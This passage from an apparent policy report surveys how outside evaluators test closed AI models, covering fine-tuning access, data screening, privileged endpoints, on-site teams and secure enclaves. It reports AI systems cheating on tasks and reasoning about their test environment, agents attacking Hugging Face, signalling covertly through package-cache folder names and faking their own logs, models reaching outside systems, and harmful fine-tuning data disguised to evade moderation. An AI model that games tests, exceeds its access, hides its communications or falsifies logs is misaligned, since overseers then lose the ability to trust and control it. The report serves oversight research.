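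The exchange requires an extra forward pass, so it takes 1.5 times as much computation as a built-in loss. This is expected for adapters, because the backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass when the original weights don't need gradients of their own. According to the documentation, a step can take up to three times as long because of how Tinker schedules the work. Fireworks AI, another hosting company, documents the same exchange for its own service.

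The method also hides the function from the host, along with any extra data that only the function uses, but the host still sees the prompts and target tokens. By November 2026, Tinker also supported custom losses that run on the server in a single pass, but the user has to send the data for those.

In both versions, a custom loss receives only log-probabilities. An evaluator can use it to compare pairs of answers, as preference training does, or to penalise a whole group of answers together. The loss cannot depend on activations, so the evaluator cannot, for example, train the model to suppress an internal pattern that precedes refusals. The chain rule would work for activations too, but the host would have to send out thousands of numbers per token for each layer involved, instead of one log-probability per target. The alternative would be to run the evaluator's function next to the model,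 as NDIF does.

### Which models outsiders can tune in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI, since 7 May 2026 organisations that had never used the platform have been unable to start training jobs. On 2 July, the company extended this restriction to organisations that had not queried a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027. An evaluator new to the platform in late 2026 therefore cannot use it.

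Existing tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. It is due to retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI suggests GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four, so even customers who still have access are tuning models from a much earlier generation. In the notice, OpenAI does not give a reason for closing the platform, and the timetable contains no mention of fine-tuning through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which Charnock and colleagues cite as a route to tuning GPT-4o.

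Google still offers fine-tuning, but the evidence on which models it covers is weaker. In 2025, its documentation listed Gemini 2.5 Pro as tunable. In a spring 2026 forum post, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer complained that no Gemini 3 model could be tuned yet. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), a secondhand summary of Google's documentation from June, adds Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite to the list. The "Pro" in its headline is the older 2.5 Pro, which Google planned to shut down on 17 October, according to another customer's post, *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*. If Google kept to that date, the only remaining models known to be tunable are from the smaller Flash line.

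Tinker's selection is much larger, and anyone can sign up. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a range from 4 billion to a trillion parameters, including models from Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS series. These are among the strongest models with public weights, but an evaluator with enough hardware could download and tune them without Tinker. The company says customers own their content on Tinker and that it never trains on that content.

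A brief exception came in November 2026, when Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Small, a model with 594 billion parameters, and let customers train it on Tinker while its weights were still private. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, according to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026). For those few days, outsiders had low-level training access to a recent model that they could not download. Because the company was about to publish the weights anyway, the episode is weak evidence of whether a developer would offer the same access to a model it meant to keep closed.

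### Screening stops evaluators too

A host that lets customers retrain its model risks having them remove its safeguards. A dataset of correct answers about nerve agents looks the same whether it comes from a terrorist or from an institute testing what a terrorist could get out of the model, so a host that blocks the dataset to stop the terrorist also stops the institute.

*Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024) describes how OpenAI screened fine-tuning data at the time. A moderation model checked every row of the dataset, and OpenAI rejected the job if even one row was flagged. When the researchers submitted openly harmful data, the moderation model flagged 99% of it and the job failed. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) studied how harmful training data affects models of different sizes. OpenAI's moderation blocked the researchers in that study from training GPT-4o and GPT-4o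 mini on one of their harmful datasets, even though they were trying to measure how vulnerable the models were, as an evaluator would.

Both studies nonetheless got harmful training past the screening by disguising the data. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* also considered three later defences (adding safety examples during training, testing the tuned model before release and filtering its answers) and found that none stopped the attack. Plain screening is still useful against careless or unskilled users. But it places a heavy burden on honest evaluators, who submit their data undisguised, while a skilled attacker may get through.

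An evaluator could also disguise data, but this would be a poor way to measure a capability because the model would have to learn the disguise along with the task. A bad score might only mean that it had not learned the disguise. The evaluator could also lose further access for breaking the host's rules.

The later defences also cause problems for an evaluation. If the host mixes examples of refusals into the training data, the model may keep refusing, and the evaluator may mistake this for a lack of capability. In a managed job, the evaluator might never find out that the host had added those examples. If the host tests models for safety after training and withholds those that fail, it would withhold exactly the models in which elicitation had worked.

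Hosts could replace simple filters with more thorough checks. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) gives an AI agent access to the training data and the tuned model, and has it score the risk. In one case, the agent examined a version of GPT-4.1 trained to get around its safeguards. It found the same suspicious instruction in all 1,000 training examples and gave the model a risk level of 9, which it labelled critical. A check like this may catch attacks that a row-by-row filter misses, because it looks for patterns across the dataset and tests what the model has learned. It would presumably also give a high score to a model tuned by a good evaluator, since that model would be dangerous if misused.

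Screening is even harder on a low-level interface. The host receives one batch at a time, so it can't inspect the whole dataset in advance. In reinforcement learning, the same answer can become more or less likely depending on the advantage that the user sends with it, so the host can't tell what the model is learning by filtering the text alone. If the user computes a custom loss on their own machine, the host never sees the training goal. A developer that offered such an interface for a closed model would have to rely more on testing the fine-tuned model and on knowing its customers.

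A host could exempt vetted evaluators from its fine-tuning filters. It would check who they are and what they plan to test, then switch off the filters for that project alone. Bucknall and Trager would open their research API at least to trusted researchers on relevant projects, and Charnock and colleagues include "unfiltered fine-tuning" in the access they propose for evaluators. Charnock and colleagues also suggest safeguards used in other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts that close automatically and logs of what each user did. The safeguards are needed because evaluators could misuse their access, and because their datasets and tuned models could help an attacker if they leaked.

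Commercial products already have many of the necessary controls. Tinker lets organisations restrict each project to named members and review a log of activity, and users can set a saved model to expire after as little as an hour. The developer's staff would still have to spend time vetting applicants and supervising their work, and the developer would decide which of its potential critics qualified. An exemption from data screening alone would also be too narrow, because even after approving an evaluator's dataset, the developer could still add refusals during training, block the finished model or filter the model's answers.

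## Developer-run access programmes and on-site secure environments

To give vetted evaluators access that ordinary customers don't get, developers have set up special remote connections, run experiments for them, and let them work inside the company. These arrangements all depend on contracts between the developer and the evaluator.

### A remote endpoint without the usual safeguards

A privileged endpoint works like a commercial API. The evaluator's program sends prompts over the internet and gets answers back, but its access key connects it to a research version of the model.

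The developer may serve a version of the model without refusal training, often called "helpful-only". In the toy transformer, this would be a version that never learned to favour "Sorry". The developer may also switch off the filters on prompts and answers, and may show the raw chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before it answers. Commercial products often show only a summary of this text. The raw version can help an evaluator tell whether a model couldn't do a task, refused to do it or did badly on purpose.

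In June 2026, OpenAI gave this kind of access to METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own. According to METR (2026), the access covered the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. But the model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) if it left those attempts out. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

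Removing the safeguards did not solve this problem, because the difficulty was deciding what counted as success. METR also saw the model reason about the test environment. It took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, since that suggested OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. A later model that misbehaved less might have improved or might have learned to avoid detection. METR says testing before release cannot determine which without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

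Government institutes have received similar endpoints. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside assessors had tested early versions of its o3 model. It said it had worked with organisations including the US and UK institutes, METR and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes voluntary agreements with the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the UK institute received internal policy documents and model versions with some protections removed, and could read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse.

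Evaluators often had little time to use this access. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its 2025 release, according to Charnock and colleagues. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests but has little chance to build new ones or repeat those that failed.

None of these accounts lists activations, gradients or fine-tuning. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model. OpenAI had given outsiders access to fine-tuning and log-probabilities in earlier years, so policy rather than engineering probably explains why METR's list from June lacks even these.

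A privileged endpoint also creates a security risk, because anyone who steals the key can use the model from anywhere, without safeguards, at least until the developer notices. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys earlier that year. It believes they reached no sensitive information. The key worked only for public models, and one for a model without safeguards would have been far more valuable to the attackers.

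### Experiments that the developer's staff run

A developer that doesn't want to build a special endpoint can run the evaluator's code itself, as Shevlane suggested. The developer's staff read the code first and check the results before returning them. This arrangement can support any method, including gradient-based methods and fine-tuning, because the staff already have the weights.

The main drawback is delay. If each round of review takes one working day and the code needs ten corrections, the evaluator waits two weeks for a usable result. Testing the code on an open model first would catch ordinary bugs, but not problems caused by unexpected behaviour in the closed model. The developer also has to find staff who understand the experiment well enough to approve it.

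Published examples are looser than this. In 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. METR recommended changes to the experiments, and OpenAI followed up on its recommendations. OpenAI calls this kind of work a methodology review. Such a review gives outsiders some influence over a fine-tuning experiment, but they have to trust the developer's account of what happened.

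In the weakest form of this arrangement, the developer only answers questions. For one evaluation, OpenAI gave METR an attestation, a formal statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that the report's argument depended on. METR reports that Anthropic also supplied an unredacted draft of an internal review and samples of test data. These let METR check some of the company's reasoning, but it could not publish Anthropic's answers about the assumptions.

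Researchers who depend on the developer's staff also depend on how those staff select data. One example is the investigation of OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search is likely to miss agents that used the board but did not join the attack. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the main board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the first set. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

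### Rooms from which only results can leave

Statistical agencies solved a similar problem long before AI developers faced it. The US Census Bureau holds confidential records on people and companies, and it lets economists study these records in Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, many of which are at universities.

The bureau requires a researcher to get approval for a specific project, pass a background check and swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality. Breaking the oath can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The researcher works in a locked room at a terminal that displays a session running on the bureau's servers. The records stay on those servers, and the session has no connection to the public internet. The researcher can read results on the screen but cannot take them away until a disclosure reviewer has checked them. The reviewer might reject a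 table if one of its cells covers so few companies that a reader could work out one company's sales.

A developer could set up a room like this for evaluators, with a terminal connected to the machines that run the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest escorts, screening of visitors, accounts that give each person only the access they need, and a ban on wireless connections from outside devices. Inside the room, evaluators could in principle use the same tools as the developer's researchers and correct their own code in minutes.

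Reviewing the results would be harder than reviewing a table of company sales. A score on 1,000 test questions is easy to approve. A probe for a layer with 8,192 activations fits in a 16-kilobyte file, but its 8,192 weights reveal the layer's width. That layer's activations for a million tokens take up about 16 gigabytes, and nobody can tell by looking at them what a competitor might learn. The simplest rule would be to release scores, charts and short excerpts and keep activations and tuned models inside the secure environment.

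The developer also has a conflict of interest that the Census Bureau mostly lacks. The bureau loses little if an economist finds that wages fell, but a finding about a model could delay a product worth billions. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol remotely, but the terms of that evaluation show the conflict. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. Both sides informally understood that the review was only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

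### Six days at OpenAI

In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site evaluation unfeasible. The Hugging Face investigation a year later showed that it was possible, though under tight limits. OpenAI invited Wijk and colleagues for two days at the end of July 2026. After they raised questions about the data, it invited them back for two more two-day visits in August.

The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and a copy of the agents' message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team used GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. OpenAI's filters for cyberattacks at first interfered with this work, and the company then provided the model without them, along with a railfree version. It also raised the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens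 a minute. Over the six days, the investigators used about $400,000 of free credits.

Even so, the investigators could study only records of what had happened. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't rerun the model under different conditions or examine its activations to see what it had represented when it joined the attack. They also relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, and found that these made mistakes. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the team was partly using a model to analyse its own misconduct.

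OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the terms. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. One noted removal concerns how the main model was trained and used, which readers would need to know to judge why the agents behaved as they did. The investigators also acknowledge that they considered whether harsh treatment would discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some decisions about the text, but they stand by their conclusions.

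In July, METR had proposed a much broader investigation, which would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes address the cause. METR expected this to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. With six days and a fixed set of questions, investigators could learn much about what the agents did, but very little about what in their training led them to do it.

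Longer visits have focused on the companies' safeguards. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents, and METR published the results in March 2026. In October, it published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The first also contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their reasoning. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the report but had no editorial control.

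### Evaluators with desks inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host independent evaluators and give them access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. At the end of the month, both companies and four others signed a White House accord that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

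Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly and already had a commercial partnership with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to developers embedding firms that do other significant business with them.

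The right to publish was also in dispute. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were seeking strict control as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. The companies worried that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. Proposed remedies included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring people from working inside two companies at the same time.

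On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had moved into its offices. They have desks, company devices and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged discussions or the architecture of the models, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when there is a strong reason. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive. METR's other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects, cannot see the team's work.

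Excluding architecture could matter for interpretability research, which tends to reveal the number and size of a model's layers. The exclusion may be hard to apply consistently if METR's team can use all the tools that Anthropic's risk staff use. If the team has to avoid every tool that reveals such details, it will have much less access to the model than an employee has.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with four organisations. It promised access to model checkpoints (copies of a model saved at points in its training), source code, training data and monitoring systems "based on what each evaluation needs", according to the announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi collects the terms of each agreement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

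| Organisation | What it will examine | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work against their developers without detection | Selected unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints from that run, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
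| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, researchers |
| Goodfire | Training runs and the causes of undesired behaviour | The internals of OpenAI's models, through Goodfire's own interpretability platform |

Apollo's team of six will stay for four months and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, whereas testers had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Access to checkpoints is another improvement, because evaluators can compare the model before and after a stage of training and see when a behaviour appeared.

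But the terms let the assessors see less than an employee can. They cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to and can withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but thezvi reaches a similar conclusion, and OpenAI says METR's assessment is narrower than METR proposed.

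Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Interviews are also less useful if employees are afraid to speak. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

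OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire is the clearest public case so far of a developer letting outsiders study the internals of its closed models. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but their main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, who want help with training and debugging, so the work is closer to consulting than an audit. The agreements with the other three mention data, checkpoints and tools for independent testing, but do not specifically promise activations, gradients or fine-tuning.

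### Proposed access levels and European law

Two proposals from January 2026 give a standard for judging these arrangements. Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, raw reasoning, filters that evaluators can switch off | Unfiltered fine-tuning, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, responses of the filters | Activations, gradients, logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss, direct access to the filters |
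| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, how safeguards work | Detailed testing methods, settings used in the product | Full internal test reports, detailed contents of training data, internal access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Cases where a release depends on the result |

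Charnock and colleagues believe companies could already offer AL2 without serious security risks. The 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were too short even for AL1. METR's endpoint for GPT-5.6 Sol came close to AL1 on model access. The embedded teams are harder to classify because they may have AL3 access to internal reports but lack the AL2 ability to fine-tune a model. Charnock and colleagues say companies need not offer the same level in every respect.

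*Frontier AI Auditing* ranks audits by how much confidence they can give. At AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1), which it calls the peak of current practice, auditors examine particular systems and rely mostly on information from the company. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and an assessment of the company as a whole, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

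The access an auditor needs depends on the audit's scope and assurance level. It can include model internals, training processes, records of how the company divides its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. The paper suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. Summaries would let the company keep the originals private, but the Hugging Face investigators' trouble with AI analysis suggests that auditors should be careful about relying on such summaries.

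The two scales measure different things. An evaluator could have AL3 access to gradients and activations and still give little assurance if the company chose the model and the evaluator could not check that choice.

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the provider's information is not enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other appropriate technical means, including source code. It must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline. Providers that refuse risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act allows these fines from August 2026.

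Article 92 does not name activations, gradients or fine-tuning. "Other technical means" could cover them, but a provider might argue that an ordinary API was enough. The power to demand access belongs to the Commission and its appointed experts, so a university or non-profit cannot use it for its own research.

The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, is more specific about routine evaluations, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. For monitoring after release, signatories must give external evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with their chains of thought. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get similar versions before release, since the security risks are about the same. They also see the Code's elicitation requirements as a reason to offer activations or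 custom losses in some cases, but say only that companies "may" do so.

### Containing the model under test

All of these arrangements keep the weights with the developer, but the model can still act on other computers. In a test of hacking skills, for example, the model writes a command and the evaluator's software runs it on a computer set up for the test. The model then reads the result and writes the next command. If that computer has an unintended connection to the internet, the model can attack real systems outside the test.

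In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026). The test environments were supposed to be sealed off, but they were misconfigured and let the models reach the internet. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and announced on 31 August that it had resumed them with new controls.

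Privileged access can make such failures more dangerous. OpenAI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber filters for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, because they would have interfered with measuring the model's skills. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. A test that leaves the filters off needs other barriers outside the model.

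Cutting off direct internet access may not be enough to isolate agents from one another. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, but they could all install software through the same internal package store. They created folders in its cache and used the folder names as messages. To prevent this, an evaluator would have to give each agent its own copy of such a service or stop agents from writing anything that others can read.

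Logs also need protection. The agents looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained at least one successful fake, in which the recorded command differed from the one the agent ran. The fakes the investigators found were small experiments. Still, an evaluator should record commands and network traffic on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach, and be able to cut the connection from there.

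This risk remains when the work is done on the developer's premises, since the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own test environment, but the developer is then clearly responsible for containment. With a remote endpoint, the evaluator may run the agent's computer while the developer decides which safeguards the model has, so they need to agree in advance who checks the network and who can stop the test. A small evaluator may find it harder to pay for this containment than to obtain the endpoint.

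## Enclaves that keep the model and the test secret from each other

The evaluators who moved into Anthropic's offices use the company's devices and tools, so they can't easily hide their test questions from it. Such questions lose their value once a developer trains on them, which often happens by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer could also deliberately train a model to underperform on a particular test, or to behave safely only during that test.

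The privacy problem that Bucknall and colleagues describe becomes mutual when each side requires something that the other wants to hide. If *P* is what a party wants to keep private and *R* is what it requires from the other party, then two overlaps exist at once:

*P*(owner) ∩ *R*(evaluator) ≠ ∅ and *P*(evaluator) ∩ *R*(owner) ≠ ∅

With an ordinary API, the second overlap exists even if the developer has no interest in the questions, because its servers must receive them to produce answers. For this reason, OpenAI's o3 model was tested on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and never on the fully secret one. Developers can promise not to log an evaluator's prompts, but the evaluator has to trust that promise, and a mistake could still put the prompts into a training set.

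The two sides could instead give both secrets to a third party they trust. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, describes this option and an alternative that replaces the third party with an enclave. The enclave receives the weights and the questions, but neither side sees the other's secret.

### How an enclave run works

Suppose a government institute wants to test a closed model on 500 secret questions about nerve agents. The institute and the model's host rent a server whose processor can create an enclave. Intel's version, TDX, and AMD's, SEV-SNP, can each protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops.

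Encryption keeps the server's owner out, but software inside the enclave can read everything there. Before sending any secrets, the institute and the developer therefore need to know what that software is. They find out through measured boot, which relies on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string. As the machine starts, each program computes the hash of the next one before handing over control. A common way to combine the hashes is

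new measurement = hash(old measurement, hash of the next program).

The chain runs from the firmware through the operating system to the evaluation software. If someone swapped in a different operating system, the measurement would change at that step and every later one.

The processor puts the measurements into an attestation report and signs it. The signing key comes from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature. Each party sends the enclave a random number that must appear in the report, so the host can't reuse an old report. The report also includes a public key that the enclave created at startup, which the parties use to encrypt what they send. Without this key, a dishonest host could show the institute a genuine report from one machine and send the institute's questions to another.

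A measurement is a string that is useful only if it can be matched to known software. Trask and colleagues therefore want the software above the chip's own firmware to be open source and reproducible, so that anyone who builds it gets the same file and the same hash. The institute could build it, or ask an auditor to, and compare the hash with the measurement in the report.

If everything matches, each party releases its secret. The developer can either send the weights through the encrypted channel or put an encrypted copy on the server in advance and send only the decryption key, which is convenient when the weights take up a terabyte. The institute does the same with its questions.

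Next, both sides have to approve the code that will use these files. PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined, collects each side's code and runs nothing until both have agreed. The parties can first exchange a mock model and mock questions to help them write compatible code.

The code may itself be secret, because the developer's code for running the model could reveal the architecture and the institute's grading code could reveal what the test looks for. Trask and colleagues let each side black out sensitive lines if those lines call only functions on an agreed list. A tool called syft-restrict checks that they do. The list might allow PyTorch's function for adding tensors but no function that opens a network connection. The institute could then approve the developer's code without learning how many layers the model has.

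This prevents hidden code from sending secrets over the network, but secrets could also leave in the results. Suppose the hidden part of the grading code can add numbers and is supposed to return a score of 0 or 1 for each question. It could add one of the model's weights to each score, so that 1.013 means a correct answer and a weight of 0.013. Addition is harmless by itself, so a list of allowed functions would not prevent this. The developer would also have to restrict the results, for example to a single whole number of correct answers.

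Large models run on GPUs, so the protection has to extend beyond the main processor. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU with a confidential mode. The GPU has to prove its identity too, and it encrypts the data it exchanges with the processor. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source prototype, combines the attestation of an Intel enclave and an H100 so that a user can check both. Trask and colleagues estimate that the extra encryption reduces speed by less than 5%.

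When the run ends, the enclave sends the results to the parties named in the agreement, then shuts down. The party that rents the server can switch it off early but has no other special powers.

### Two pilots, one with real secrets

OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic tried this procedure in 2024, using a public model and public test data in place of secret ones. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model released in 2019, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a dataset of biology questions and answers. The enclave was on a Microsoft Azure server with an AMD processor and an H100.

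Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives the evaluation time only as under two hours.

The aim was to find out whether two organisations could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement, and they could. Five questions are too few to measure what a model knows about biology. The process was slow for such a simple test. If each revision took both organisations 28 minutes, ten revisions would take nearly five hours. Participants also found the technical detail hard to follow and asked for something like the lock icon that browsers show for secure websites.

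The pilot did not hide the model's architecture, which was already public. For closed models, the team suggested using NNsight, the library behind NDIF, so that a researcher could propose an experiment without seeing every part of the model.

In the summer of 2026, AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite using an enclave that held real secrets. The model was the fastest and cheapest in its family and had been generally available for more than a year, although Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) call it "frontier class" in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*.

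AVERI took its prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed them before. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. The model ran on Google Cloud, in an enclave with an Intel processor and one H100.

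Only AVERI could decrypt the answers from its run, and its staff graded them. It then gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), but nobody published a safety score. The run still showed the public that the method could work with a commercial model. AVERI says it took no payment for the work.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google could not see the prompts or responses and the evaluators could not see the weights. Trask and colleagues are more cautious in their technical report and acknowledge departures from their design. Some of Google's code remained proprietary because rewriting the model to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew and accepted that nobody outside Google could fully inspect this code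 and that syft-restrict could not check it against the list.

AVERI also had to trust Google to confirm what was running. In the full design, each party checks the attestation report itself, but in the pilot a Google service signed and verified it. Google's operating system was open source, but outsiders could not build an identical copy because the build required private signing keys.

An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud provider. Trask and colleagues argue that the provider and the chip maker would have to work together to break it. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, the party AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from. The pilot therefore protected the prompts well against Google accidentally logging and training on them, but less well against a deliberate attempt by Google to read them. Accidents are probably the bigger worry for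 most benchmarks, but an institute with classified questions would need stronger protection.

A neutral cloud provider would remove part of this problem. Open-source versions of the remaining code would too, but Google would have to redo them whenever it changed the model's design. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review, not computing time.

Both pilots gave the evaluator only the model's outputs, not its activations or gradients, so they made black-box testing more private but did not extend it to the model's internals. This was partly a choice, since researchers in the 2024 pilot could submit any Python code that both sides approved. But if every new experiment needs approval, studying those internals would involve the same delays as having the developer's staff run the experiments.

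### Reading internals inside an enclave

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that researchers now broadly agree that secure infrastructure can make deeper access possible, but it notes a gap between what is possible and what anyone has built. The most detailed plan for closing that gap comes from Alejandro Tlaie, who works with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, and colleagues. Their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, proposes that developers and evaluators agree on a standard set of operations instead of approving each program from scratch.

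The model would run in an enclave behind an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", through which the evaluator would request measurements without getting the raw parameters. The results would then go through an egress pipeline, which would control what can leave.

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) lists four kinds of analysis in the version that Pour Demain described in a whitepaper. The evaluator could capture activations and steer the model, as with the toy transformer.

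The interface would also report expert routing. Many large models contain groups of small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. An evaluator could check whether questions about dangerous pathogens use different experts from other biology questions. A difference might help locate where the model handles a hazardous topic, but it would not prove that the model has any particular knowledge.

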